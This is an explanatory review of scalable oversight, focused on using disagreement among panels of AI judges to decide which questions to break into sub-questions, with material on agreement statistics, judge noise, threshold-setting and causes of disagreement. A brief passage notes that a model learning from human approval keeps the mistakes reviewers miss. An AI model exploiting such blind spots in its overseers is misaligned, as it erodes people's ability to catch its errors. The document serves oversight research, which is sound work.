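# Using disagreement among overseers to decide which questions to break down

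## The oversight problem and the proposal

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot properly check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions that address different problems. One, from 2016, concerns making good use of limited human attention. The other, from 2022, concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task being supervised.

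One proposal for making good use of limited human attention is to have several reviewers, human or AI, judge the same piece of work separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, someone breaks the question into smaller questions, and the reviewers judge those instead. Most work then gets only a quick review, which leaves more time for the disputed cases. The proposal assumes that disagreement identifies the work most in need of a second look and that smaller questions are easier to answer correctly.

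### Why people cannot just check the work

Part of the problem is the volume of AI output to review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if reviewers cannot keep pace with its model Claude.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) list reasons a person may be unable to evaluate an outcome. The material may be extremely technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein. An outcome's effects may also be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

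Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before most of it is beyond expert understanding. Some AI output in mathematics already is. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof runs to millions of lines of code, and mathematicians cannot follow it (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They can still be sure it is correct because Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of its modules without an error, and independently written checking programs accepted the proof (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

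Most work has no such checker. Judging a summary of medical studies, for example, means deciding which omissions matter and how strong a conclusion the studies support. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks like the proof "crisp", because success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, and tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy". People find some fuzzy tasks easy, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The worrying ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Training makes the problem worse, because a model that learns from human approval will tend to drop the mistakes that reviewers catch and keep the ones they miss.

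### Judges, panels and rubrics

Suppose a hospital asks a language model to summarise twelve trials of a blood-pressure drug. The summary concludes that the drug lowers the risk of stroke in older patients. Three judges each read it and answer the question "Is this summary accurate enough to rely on?" Two say yes and one says no.

A *judge*, or *overseer*, is any person or model that gives a verdict on an AI system's output. A *panel* is a group of judges who independently give verdicts on the same *item*, which here is the summary together with the question about it. Each of the three answers is a *whole-question verdict*, because it answers the original question without breaking it into parts. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for judging an output. A rubric for the hospital's summary might require that every figure match its source and that the text mention serious side effects.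 *Inter-judge agreement* measures how often judges give the same verdict, sometimes with a correction for matches expected by chance.

Researchers now routinely use panels of AI models. These panels usually agree, but splits like the hospital's 2–1 are not rare. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three models from different companies judged whether pairs of statements in privacy policies contradicted each other. They were unanimous on 84% of the pairs in one collection and 81% in another. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) used five GPT-5 judges to decide whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. All five agreed on 446 of 552 cases (81%), while 69 split 4–1 and 37 split 3–2. So perhaps one item in five divides such a panel, though the share will vary with the task and the judges.

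Panels can also judge each criterion separately. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models vote on each assertion in a list, and much of their disagreement arises because Gemini 3.1 Pro is stricter than the other two. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a study of AI agents that develop financial strategies, has two reviewers apply a rubric and counts them as agreeing on a criterion only if they match on both the finding and the strength of the evidence for it. Cases they cannot settle go to *arbitration*, which in its simplest form is a decision by one further judge.

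### What earlier proposals break down

The idea of splitting up a task that is too hard to judge is older than these panels. Three proposals from 2018 shaped it.

Iterated amplification breaks a question into smaller ones. In the version described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person picks useful sub-questions, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the person uses those answers to answer the original question. The system then trains on the person's answer, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better system.

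Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, breaks the evaluation of a model's output into simpler tasks. For example, a user assessing a model-written novel gets help from AI assistants that summarise the plot or check the grammar, but still makes the final judgement. People train the assistants for these tasks with reward modelling too.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Debate breaks the argument down into a tree of possible points and replies, and the judge follows a single line through the tree without ever seeing all of it.

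In each of these schemes, one person makes the deciding judgement. Bowkis and colleagues object that this person may not be able to judge clearly and correctly, because some sub-questions will still be hard enough for experts to disagree about. They say decomposition still helps as long as each sub-question is easier to judge correctly than the original, but they regard how often that holds in alignment research as an open question. Using a panel makes some of this difficulty visible, because a question that divides experts can also divide the panel, but it does not remove the difficulty.

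### The loop

Put together, the proposal is a loop.

1. Each judge on the panel gives a whole-question verdict without seeing the others'.
2. A *disagreement trigger* sets how much disagreement is too much. Below that threshold the panel's verdict stands and work on the item ends. Above it, the item becomes a *disputed item*.
3. A person or a model looks for the cause of the dispute. With luck this turns up a *crux*, the single premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
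4. *Decomposition* replaces the original question with several *sub-questions* whose answers should settle it.
5. The panel judges the sub-questions.
6. *Recombination* turns the answers to the sub-questions into an answer to the original question, by a rule such as "reliable only if every part passes".
7. A sub-question that still divides the panel can go round again. When nothing remains in dispute, or the budget runs out, the process stops. Anything still open can go to arbitration, or the panel can report that it could not decide.

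If the hospital's threshold is any dissent, its 2–1 split sets off the trigger. The dissenting judge may have noticed that the summary leaves out a trial with an unfavourable result. A good set of sub-questions would then include "Does the summary cover all twelve trials?", and the answer might change the other two judges' minds. But the dissenter may have seen the same things as the others and have a higher standard for medical summaries. Finer questions about the trials will not settle that difference, so the loop looks for the cause of the disagreement before it breaks the question down.

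The loop lies between two simpler policies. Under the first, a hospital breaks down no questions, takes the majority vote and accepts the summary. This takes little work, but a narrow majority can depend heavily on which judges are on the panel. In one of the two collections in *Privacy Washing*, the Google model voted "contradiction" on 6.5% of pairs, the Anthropic model on 13.0% and the OpenAI model on 16.4%. The panel confirmed 32 contradictions in that collection, 12 unanimously and 20 by a majority, so a different trio of judges could have produced quite a different count.

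Breaking down every question takes many verdicts. Suppose a hospital has 100 summaries, three judges and six sub-questions per summary. Judging every sub-question takes 1,800 verdicts. The loop takes 300 verdicts on the whole questions and, if a fifth of the summaries are disputed, another 360 on the sub-questions for those summaries. The total is 660, not counting the work of diagnosing disputes and writing the sub-questions.

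Breaking a question into smaller checks can also lead a reviewer to reject true claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a reviewer who accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks. Each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a sound summary passes each of six independent checks with probability 0.95, it passes all six with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so a hospital that required all six would reject roughly a quarter of its sound summaries. The same analysis also identifies conditions in which a series of small checks meets its error targets while one big check with equal resources does not. In a worked example with assumed levels of mental load, five small random checks of a matrix product were enough, but multiplying the matrices directly was not. The advantage depends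 on how much easier each small check is than the big one.

The loop's savings are worthwhile only if agreement among judges is a decent sign of correctness. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) compares a single judge, an independent panel, a panel that deliberates, and routing uncertain or high-risk cases to a specialist or second judge. Errors that the judges share pass through all of these arrangements. The loop misses them too, because it breaks down a question only when judges disagree, and in an *agreed error* every judge gives the same wrong verdict.

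Selective routing depends on the first judge recognising which cases need help, and AI judges may be poor at this. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which borrows methods from the refereeing of wargames, gave the AI judges on its panel the option of abstaining. None of them abstained in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56. A disagreement trigger has the advantage that no judge needs to admit doubt, but in the same experiment disagreement was no better as a warning sign. Rulings flipped 9.1% of the time when the panel's scores were close together and 10.5% when they were far apart, and the correlation between spread and flipping was 0.02. The loop's assumption that disagreement identifies unreliable rulings therefore failed in this experiment, though this is a single experiment with an unusual task, and it measured whether rulings were stable, not whether they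 were right.

### Two kinds of disagreement

"Disagreement" has two meanings in this literature. The loop responds to disagreement between overseers, the judges who give verdicts, while debate relies on disagreement between the AI systems that argue in front of a judge.

In most debate experiments, the researchers create the disagreement. For example, Carro, Mester and colleagues assign one debater the true statement and the other the false one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). These debaters would oppose each other just as firmly on an easy question as on a hard one, so their disagreement doesn't show which questions need more effort.

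*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies disagreement that arises naturally. Two AI experts answer a question independently, and the study focuses on questions where their answers differ. The experts look for the crux, which may be a disputed premise, an inference step or a sub-question, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then decides. This kind of disagreement carries information about the question, and the search for a crux is close to step 3 of the loop. But the disagreement is between the systems being supervised, so it does not show whether a panel of overseers would have disagreed.

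Disagreement between debaters and disagreement among overseers can each occur without the other. If the hospital set two models to argue for and against its summary, all three judges might find the critic's case hopeless. The debaters would disagree but the overseers would not, so the question would not be broken down. In the original example, the judges disagree even though there are no debaters. Debate experiments before that of Carro and colleagues used a single judge for each debate, so overseers could not disagree in them. Carro and colleagues used panels of three to seven judges, which allow both kinds of disagreement at once. Evidence from debate therefore bears mostly on how to locate and settle a dispute, and much less on when to start looking for one.

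### Evidence for the parts and for the whole

There is much better evidence on the parts of the loop than on the loop as a whole. No known study compares the whole loop with other uses of the same budget, though a few come close.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares decomposing solutions to look for errors with plain repeated voting, at similar computing budgets. Decomposition did at least as well at every budget shown, measured by correct rejections with a cap on wrongful ones. This is encouraging for steps 4 to 6, but it doesn't test the trigger, because the comparison didn't use disagreement among judges to decide which solutions to decompose.

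*BudgetVerify* (2026) varies how much it checks each answer to questions about financial reports. For all six models studied, selective checking improved accuracy a lot at first and less as the checks required more resources. So checking some answers more than others can be worthwhile. But the system decides how much to check using features of the answer that are available before checking starts, and does not use disagreement among judges.

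Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature even to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step supervision for use with working AI agents.

Disagreement is already used as a trigger for further review. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three readers classified 651 descriptions of funding according to whether the money paid for research. They disagreed on 152, discussed those together, and reached a unanimous decision on each, though for 28 the decision was "unclear". They could see their first labels during the discussion, and they did not break the question down. They did not revisit the other 499 texts, so the exercise cannot show how many errors they had agreed on. Those 499 include 173 texts that some readers had labelled "not research"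 and others "unclear", which the rule counted as agreement.

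## Measuring disagreement and setting the trigger

Setting a disagreement trigger means choosing a threshold and a measure of how far apart the judges are on an item. There is little to decide when three judges answer yes or no, because either all three agree or one dissents. The choice of measure starts to matter with larger panels, numerical scores, or extra verdicts such as "cannot tell".

### Measuring disagreement on one item

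The simplest measure of disagreement is the share of judge pairs that differ. A panel of J judges contains J(J − 1)/2 pairs, so three judges form three pairs. In the hospital's 2–1 split, the dissenter differs from both other judges, so two of the three pairs differ and the share is 0.67. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses the share of pairs that agree. It treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high confidence, a 2–1 split as medium and a three-way split as low.

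When judges give scores, the easiest measure of disagreement is the range, the highest score minus the lowest. In *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing*, Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges score answers from 0 to 5 and flagged any answer with a range of 3 or more for review. An answer with scores of 5, 4 and 1 has a range of 4, so it would be flagged.

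The range ignores every score between the highest and lowest. Variance, Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/J, uses all the scores by averaging their squared distances from the panel's mean. If five judges score one answer 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 and another 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1, the range is the same for both answers. But the variance is 2.56 for the first and 3.84 for the second, which distinguishes a lone outlier from a divided panel.

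Entropy suits verdicts that have no natural order. The formula is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of judges who gave verdict k. It is 0 for a unanimous panel, 0.92 for a 2–1 split and 1.58 when three judges give three different verdicts. One drawback is that it treats a split between "yes" and "cannot tell" the same as a split between "yes" and "no". The readers in *Counting Under Disagreement* instead treated "not research" and "unclear" as agreement. Whoever sets the trigger has to decide which combinations of verdicts count as a dispute.

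### Agreement across a dataset

Most studies of AI judges report a different sort of number, which summarises agreement over a whole collection of items. Cohen's kappa compares two judges:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each voted independently at their usual rates. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar comparison for any number of judges, using observed disagreement (Dₒ) and expected disagreement (Dₑ): α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

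Neither can serve as a trigger, because the chance term depends on how often the judges give each verdict across the dataset, and a single item has no such rate. Alpha for one yes-or-no item is 0 for any split, whether 2–1 or 3–2, and undefined when the judges agree.

Lopsided data can also make these statistics misleading. Suppose two judges ignore the items and each says "correct" at random 95% of the time. Both say "correct" on 90.25% of items and both say "incorrect" on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Free-marginal kappa assumes that chance alone would produce agreement on half of all yes-or-no items, so it gives (0.905 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.81, which looks excellent. Cohen's kappa accounts for how often each judge says "correct", so Pₑ is also 0.905 and kappa is 0. Cohen's kappa is the better measure here because the judges agree only by chance. A trigger based on their disagreement would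 send a random 9.5% of items to further work.

A kappa near 0 doesn't prove that judges are guessing, though. In one set of ratings in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI tools for extracting legal reasoning, the scores matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. When almost all ratings fall in one category, the agreement expected by chance is so high that a few mismatches can push kappa below zero.

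For this reason *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out Cohen's kappa and reports raw agreement, free-marginal kappa (under the name PABAK) and Gwet's AC1. This choice avoids the false alarm, but the random judges above would have scored 0.81 on PABAK. Raw agreement can also make judges look more reliable than they are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 34 to 41 percentage points. It seems safer to report several figures together, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does with alpha, pairwise kappa and raw agreement.

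*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the most specific advice on which statistics to choose. To check one judge against human labels on yes-or-no questions, it recommends accuracy, Cohen's kappa and the confusion matrix, a two-by-two table that counts each combination of human and judge verdicts. The table shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, which accuracy and kappa cannot show.

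For a panel, they recommend one measure of agreement between judges, plus a confusion matrix for each judge. The usual candidates are Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several judges. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two are nearly equal. With three judges, 100 items and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, alpha is only 0.0013 higher, so reporting both adds almost nothing.

Rao and Callison-Burch also warn against pooling verdicts across a rubric's criteria. In their example, one criterion is easy and often met, with a kappa of 0.9, while another is hard and rarely met, with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa of about 0.85, but averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would miss the criterion on which the judges most need help.

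### Separating disagreement from noise

An AI judge can disagree with itself, even with its randomness setting at zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical comparisons at that setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict about 5% of the time overall, and about 40% of the time on items where its verdicts weren't all the same. Rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge.

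Small flip rates can produce many false disputes. Suppose three judges would normally agree on every item, but each departs from its usual verdict on 5% of runs, independently of the others. They will split on 1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³, or about 14% of items. If all the flips instead fall on the same eighth of the items, where each judge flips 40% of the time, the average flip rate is still 5%, but the judges split on about 9% of all items. In both cases, noise could account for a good part of the splits in the panels described earlier, which occurred on about one item in five.

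The remedy is to run each judge several times and compare the judges' most common verdicts. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. If the judges still disagree when each one is consistent across its own runs, the difference between them is real. A disagreement that disappears may still be informative, because judges' verdicts vary most on close calls, but it gives the loop nothing stable to diagnose.

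How much disagreement survives this test depends on the judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran a judge ten times and compared the spread of its scores with the spread across three judges. The standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 within a judge and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges. Measured as variance (the standard deviation squared), the differences between judges were roughly 5 to 17 times as large as the noise within a judge. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found a ratio of about 13.

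The exception is *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran two judges, one of them the small model GPT-4o-mini, 50 times on 29 questions. Run-to-run noise made up 44.7% of the variance in their scores. A panel of judges like these would need many reruns to distinguish real disagreement from noise.

A trigger can also fire needlessly when one judge is consistently harsher than another. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score Brazilian student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 tracked human scores about equally well. With those two on a panel, a 150-point threshold on the range of scores would flag most essays, whatever their quality.

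A partial fix is to measure each judge's average offset on a set of human-scored essays and subtract it before calculating the range. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to get most of the possible improvement. The correction needs repeating when a model changes, because version upgrades shifted scores by up to 133 points. Rerunning the judges made each one's scores more stable but no more accurate.

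### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more disputes in which the dissenter was right, but it also sends more items to further work. In the clinical-trial panel of five, acting on any dissent would send on 106 of the 552 cases. Acting only on 3–2 splits would send on about a third as many, but would accept the majority verdict whenever only one judge dissents. The better policy depends on how often the lone dissenter is right, and measuring that requires some items with known answers.

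Researchers in selective evaluation use labelled items to set thresholds with a statistical guarantee. A judge gives a verdict when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied this to AI judges that pick the better of two answers. A user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people. The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and uses the errors among labelled items that pass it to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for the small sample. It then loosens the threshold in steps, stopping when the limit exceeds the error rate the target allows.

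For example, 5 errors among 100 accepted items give an upper limit of about 9%, which meets a 10% target. Six errors give a limit slightly above 10%, so the threshold fails even though the observed error rate is 6%. The extra caution is useful. In a test on summaries with 500 labelled items, Jung and colleagues met a 90% agreement target in 90.8% of runs while accepting 55.7% of items. GPT-4 with a threshold set by matching the observed error rate to the target accepted 57.7% of items but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

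Their confidence score measures disagreement. They prompt one model several times, each time with examples of a different person's judgements, and confidence falls when these simulated annotators disagree. If confidence is too low, a stronger model judges the item, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. People also disagreed more about the items on which the system abstained. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on those items, compared with 90.2% on the accepted items.

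*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a later method that needs only two runs of the judge. The judge compares two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The method averages the probabilities the judge gives to preferring answer A in each order, and uses the entropy of that average as its measure of uncertainty. For example, if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7. A judge swayed by the order of the answers therefore counts as unsure.

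Badshah and colleagues set the threshold using a running total over the labelled items. With a 10% error target, each correct verdict that the judge accepts subtracts 0.1, each wrong one adds 0.9, and the total must be −1 or lower. A hundred accepted items may then include 9 errors, compared with 5 under the method of Jung and colleagues. The guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over possible sets of labelled items, so any particular set may give a threshold that is too loose. In tests with a 10% target, errors averaged just under 10%, but on MT-Bench the judges accepted only 25% to 54% of items, depending on the model.

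When a panel mixes different models, some judges almost always abstain under a shared threshold, because a confidence margin that is large for one model may be small for another. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, found that setting each judge's threshold separately let errors reach 15.4%, above the guaranteed limit of 10%. They instead raise or lower all the thresholds together, keeping the ratios between them fixed, and test the panel's majority vote each time.

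Cheng and colleagues limit wrong verdicts as a share of all items, including those on which the panel abstains. In one of their tests with several runs of the same model, the panel accepted 49.5% of items and gave wrong verdicts on 9.7% of all items. That is within the 10% limit, but about one in five of the accepted verdicts was wrong. The error rate among accepted items is the one that matters here, because the loop stops work on them.

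Most of these systems abstain or hand over to a stronger judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) comes closer to the loop by sending uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation and abstaining only if they remain uncertain. Its guarantee covers both thresholds together, and the system accepts more items than one that abstains immediately. This suggests that a trigger followed by decomposition could also have a guarantee, although the study did not test decomposition. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends such guarantees to judging entire runs of AI agents.

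The guarantees assume that later items resemble the labelled ones, but the method can still work when they differ somewhat. Jung and colleagues met their target in more than 90% of runs even when the answers came from models absent from the labelled set. A harder problem is that the labels come from people, who systematically misjudge some fuzzy tasks. On those tasks, a threshold could meet its target for agreement with people and still let through errors that everyone shares. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors also make disagreement between models an unreliable signal.

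### Disputed items and risky items

People may want a trigger to find items that reasonable judges dispute, or items where a mistake would have serious consequences. Yadav (2026) shows in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* that the best signal for finding one kind of item can be poor for finding the other.

The study used 142,658 online comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not toxic. Disagreement was highest when half the raters called a comment toxic. Yadav put ten yes-or-no questions about each comment to a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities. One asked whether the comment was toxic. Six asked about facets of toxicity: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexual content. The other three asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

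Yadav then tested which signals could find the quarter of comments that divided people most, and scored each signal by AUROC. This is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen disputed comment above a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | AUROC for finding human disagreement |
|---|---|
| The model's own confidence on the main question | 0.46 |
| Spread over the six facets of toxicity | 0.75 |
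| Spread over the three other sub-questions | 0.52 |

"Spread" here means the average entropy of the model's answers, so it is high when several answers are close to 50%. The model's confidence was no better than chance, and the model was often sure about sarcastic comments that split the raters. The six facets did much better, apparently because they matched the things people disagreed about. Asking more questions doesn't fully explain the gain, because every possible set of three facets beat the three badly matched questions, and single facets averaged 0.66.

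The gain was unreliable, however. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the facets raised AUROC only from 0.562 to 0.607. They made the signal worse for three specialist toxicity models, whose own confidence already tracked disagreement. On a second dataset of 7,599 comments labelled for hate speech, the facets scored 0.52 and gave no gain. Yadav's explanation is that facets of toxicity did not match the sources of disagreement about hate speech. If so, anyone using this method has to choose new sub-questions for each task and check them against real disagreements.

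The ranking reversed when the goal was to avoid serious mistakes. Yadav assigned a penalty of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to asking a person. Each method's score was the area under a curve of penalty against the share of comments decided automatically, so lower is better. Using the model's own confidence to choose which comments to send to a person scored 0.504. Using the spread over facets scored 0.542, hardly better than choosing at random (0.546).

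A worked example shows why. Yadav treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. If half the raters call a comment toxic, the expected cost is 2.5 for leaving it up and 0.5 for removing it. Asking a person also costs 0.5, so asking saves nothing, even though disagreement is at its highest. If only one rater in six calls a comment toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected cost of about 0.83. Asking a person then saves 0.33, even though the raters mostly agree.

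The model's confidence did well partly by accident. Its probabilities were much too high. When it gave 50%, only about 24% of raters on average called the comment toxic, so its least confident answers happened to fall near the one-in-six point where human help is most useful. That might not happen with another model or other costs. Yadav found that ranking comments directly by expected cost, after correcting the probabilities, worked just as well (0.505), so that is the better rule to copy. The model's confidence did better than the spread in 12 of the 15 cost settings Yadav tried, and did worse only where missing a toxic comment was just twice as bad as removing a harmless one.

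The study predicts disagreement among human raters from one model's answers. It doesn't test a panel of overseers or show that breaking a question down leads to better verdicts, but it gives a good reason to treat disputed items and risky items as sets that only partly overlap. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) found the same difference between them in panels of AI judges. Its risk score also depends on how well each judge fits the panel's usual pattern and whether small changes to the input alter the verdict, and some items score as risky despite strong agreement.

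So disagreement shouldn't be the loop's only trigger. A hospital might further check every summary that could change a patient's treatment, even after a unanimous verdict, but accept a 2–1 majority on a newsletter summary.

### What the trigger saves

The hospital's calculation for 100 summaries works the same way at a larger scale. With 10,000 items, 15% of them disputed, and again three judges and six sub-questions per breakdown, the loop takes 30,000 initial judgments and 27,000 on sub-questions, or 57,000 in total. Breaking down every item would take 180,000.

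The saving depends mainly on the share of disputed items. Each extra percentage point adds 1,800 judgments, and with six sub-questions the loop still saves judgments until about 83% of items are disputed. The threshold methods above often leave around half the items unresolved. If 45% of items were broken down, the total would be 111,000 judgments.

Controlling for noise can cost more than the decomposition itself:

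| Policy | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Loop, 15% disputed, each judge runs once | 57,000 |
| Loop, with five runs per judge on split items only | up to 75,000 |
| Loop, with five runs per judge on every item | 177,000 |
| Break down every item | 180,000 |

Running the judges five times on every item uses up almost all of the saving. Rerunning only the items on which they split takes far fewer runs and removes false disputes before anyone works on them. However, it misses items on which the judges happened to agree but would have split on another run.

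These totals assume that a sub-question takes as much work to judge as a whole question. For a person who has already read a twelve-trial summary, six short questions may take less time than six full reviews. Yadav's model answered all ten questions for about the price of one, $0.000025 per comment. At that price, a trigger saves almost no money on the model's judging, so the reason to use one is the human time it saves.

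## Why overseers disagree and which response fits each cause

The trigger detects disagreement among judges but not its cause. The hospital's dissenter may have misread a figure, which a sub-question could expose, or may have higher standards, which no sub-question would change. Breaking down one summary takes 18 further judgments (three judges answering six sub-questions each), so it makes sense to find out first why the judges disagree.

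Most of what researchers know about the causes of disagreement comes from studies of annotators, the people who label text and images to train and test AI systems. These studies are relevant to step 3 of the loop, the diagnosis. Other studies test alternatives to decomposition that would draw on the same budget, but none compares its alternative with decomposition on the same disputed items.

### Disagreement as information

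Annotation projects have traditionally kept the majority label and treated the other labels as noise. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, call this a "consensus trap".

Aroyo and Welty (2015) make an influential case against the practice in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. Workers agreed completely about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence on using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, because it implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't say so. The disagreement was useful because it identified an unclear sentence.

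Aroyo and Welty turn this into a clarity score. They divide the number of votes for the most popular relation by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts for every relation. A sentence with unanimous votes scores 1, and one whose votes split 4, 4 and 3 scores 4/√41, or about 0.62.

The same votes help assess the workers and the categories. A worker who often disagrees with the crowd and rarely agrees with anyone else is probably careless, and these measures were more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. Aroyo and Welty remove the least clear sentences from that calculation, so that a worker with a difficult batch doesn't look careless. If workers confuse two relations, such as "cause" and "side effect", across many sentences, the categories are probably at fault.

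This means that a panel's record of other disputes often helps explain why its overseers disagree on a given question. A single 2–1 vote looks the same whether the dissenter is careless, the summary is unclear or the criterion is vague. Three votes are also too few to show much about how unclear one item is, since Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 workers per sentence before the distribution of votes settled. But over many items, even a small panel builds up a record for each judge and each criterion.

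Some disagreements may persist because the question has no single answer for sub-questions to find. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another very often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context the raters saw. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that some variation is genuine, because a task is subjective or has several plausible answers, and lists datasets that keep every annotator's label. Persistence alone doesn't prove that a question has no single answer, though, because half a panel can be persistently wrong. Many oversight questions, such as whether a summary omits a trial, do have a right answer.

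### Slips and missing knowledge

A slip is a mistake that a judge would correct on a second look, such as reading 0.7 as 7. Slips show little pattern across items, and the verdict usually changes when the judge repeats the task. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers three judges who each err independently on 4.5% of verdicts. Those judges agree on all ten outputs in a set only about a quarter of the time, so keeping only the criteria that never split them would throw out about three-quarters of the criteria because of slips alone.

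Sub-questions can catch a careless mistake by sending the judges back to the right figure, but having one more judge look at the whole question can also catch it, with a small fraction of the work.

Missing knowledge is different because a judge who lacks a fact will repeat the same verdict until someone supplies it. The best test is to supply the fact and see whether the verdict changes. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) did something similar with AI judges that graded exam-style answers. Their reliability, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency between judges, was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 without that answer.

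The detailed criteria therefore added nothing measurable once the judges knew the answer. Like those criteria, sub-questions direct a judge's attention but don't provide the facts. It would usually be better to give all three judges the missing trial report and ask the original question again, which takes three judgments. Decomposition can still help when nobody knows which fact is missing, because a question like "Does the summary cover all twelve trials?" shows the judges what to look up. However, the reliability figures measure consistency, and judges who share a wrong reference answer will be consistent too.

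More knowledge doesn't always help either. Aroyo and Welty's medical experts marked one sentence as stating that haemophilia causes a joint disease, because they knew that it does. The sentence only mentioned a relationship between the two, and the crowd workers, who read more literally, labelled it correctly. Across all relations, the crowd's accuracy was 0.81 and the experts' was 0.79. An expert brought in to settle a dispute about what a text says may rely on medical knowledge instead of the text.

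### Ambiguous questions and criteria

The hospital's question, "Is this summary accurate enough to rely on?", is ambiguous because it leaves out what someone would rely on the summary for. One judge may be thinking of a prescribing decision and another of background reading. A criterion with this kind of ambiguity typically splits the panel on many different items, with no one judge always in the minority.

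A layered analysis can narrow down where two people disagree. Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav (2022), in *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, used 2,209 sentences from news articles, which two annotators had marked for three plot elements: a complication, a resolution and a success. After the annotation was complete, Levi and colleagues split the task into two levels, checking first whether the annotators agreed that a sentence contained any element, and then whether they agreed on which.

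Average kappa on the "whether" level was only 0.70. On the individual elements it was 0.71 overall, but 0.83 after excluding sentences on which the annotators disagreed about "whether". Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as a plot.

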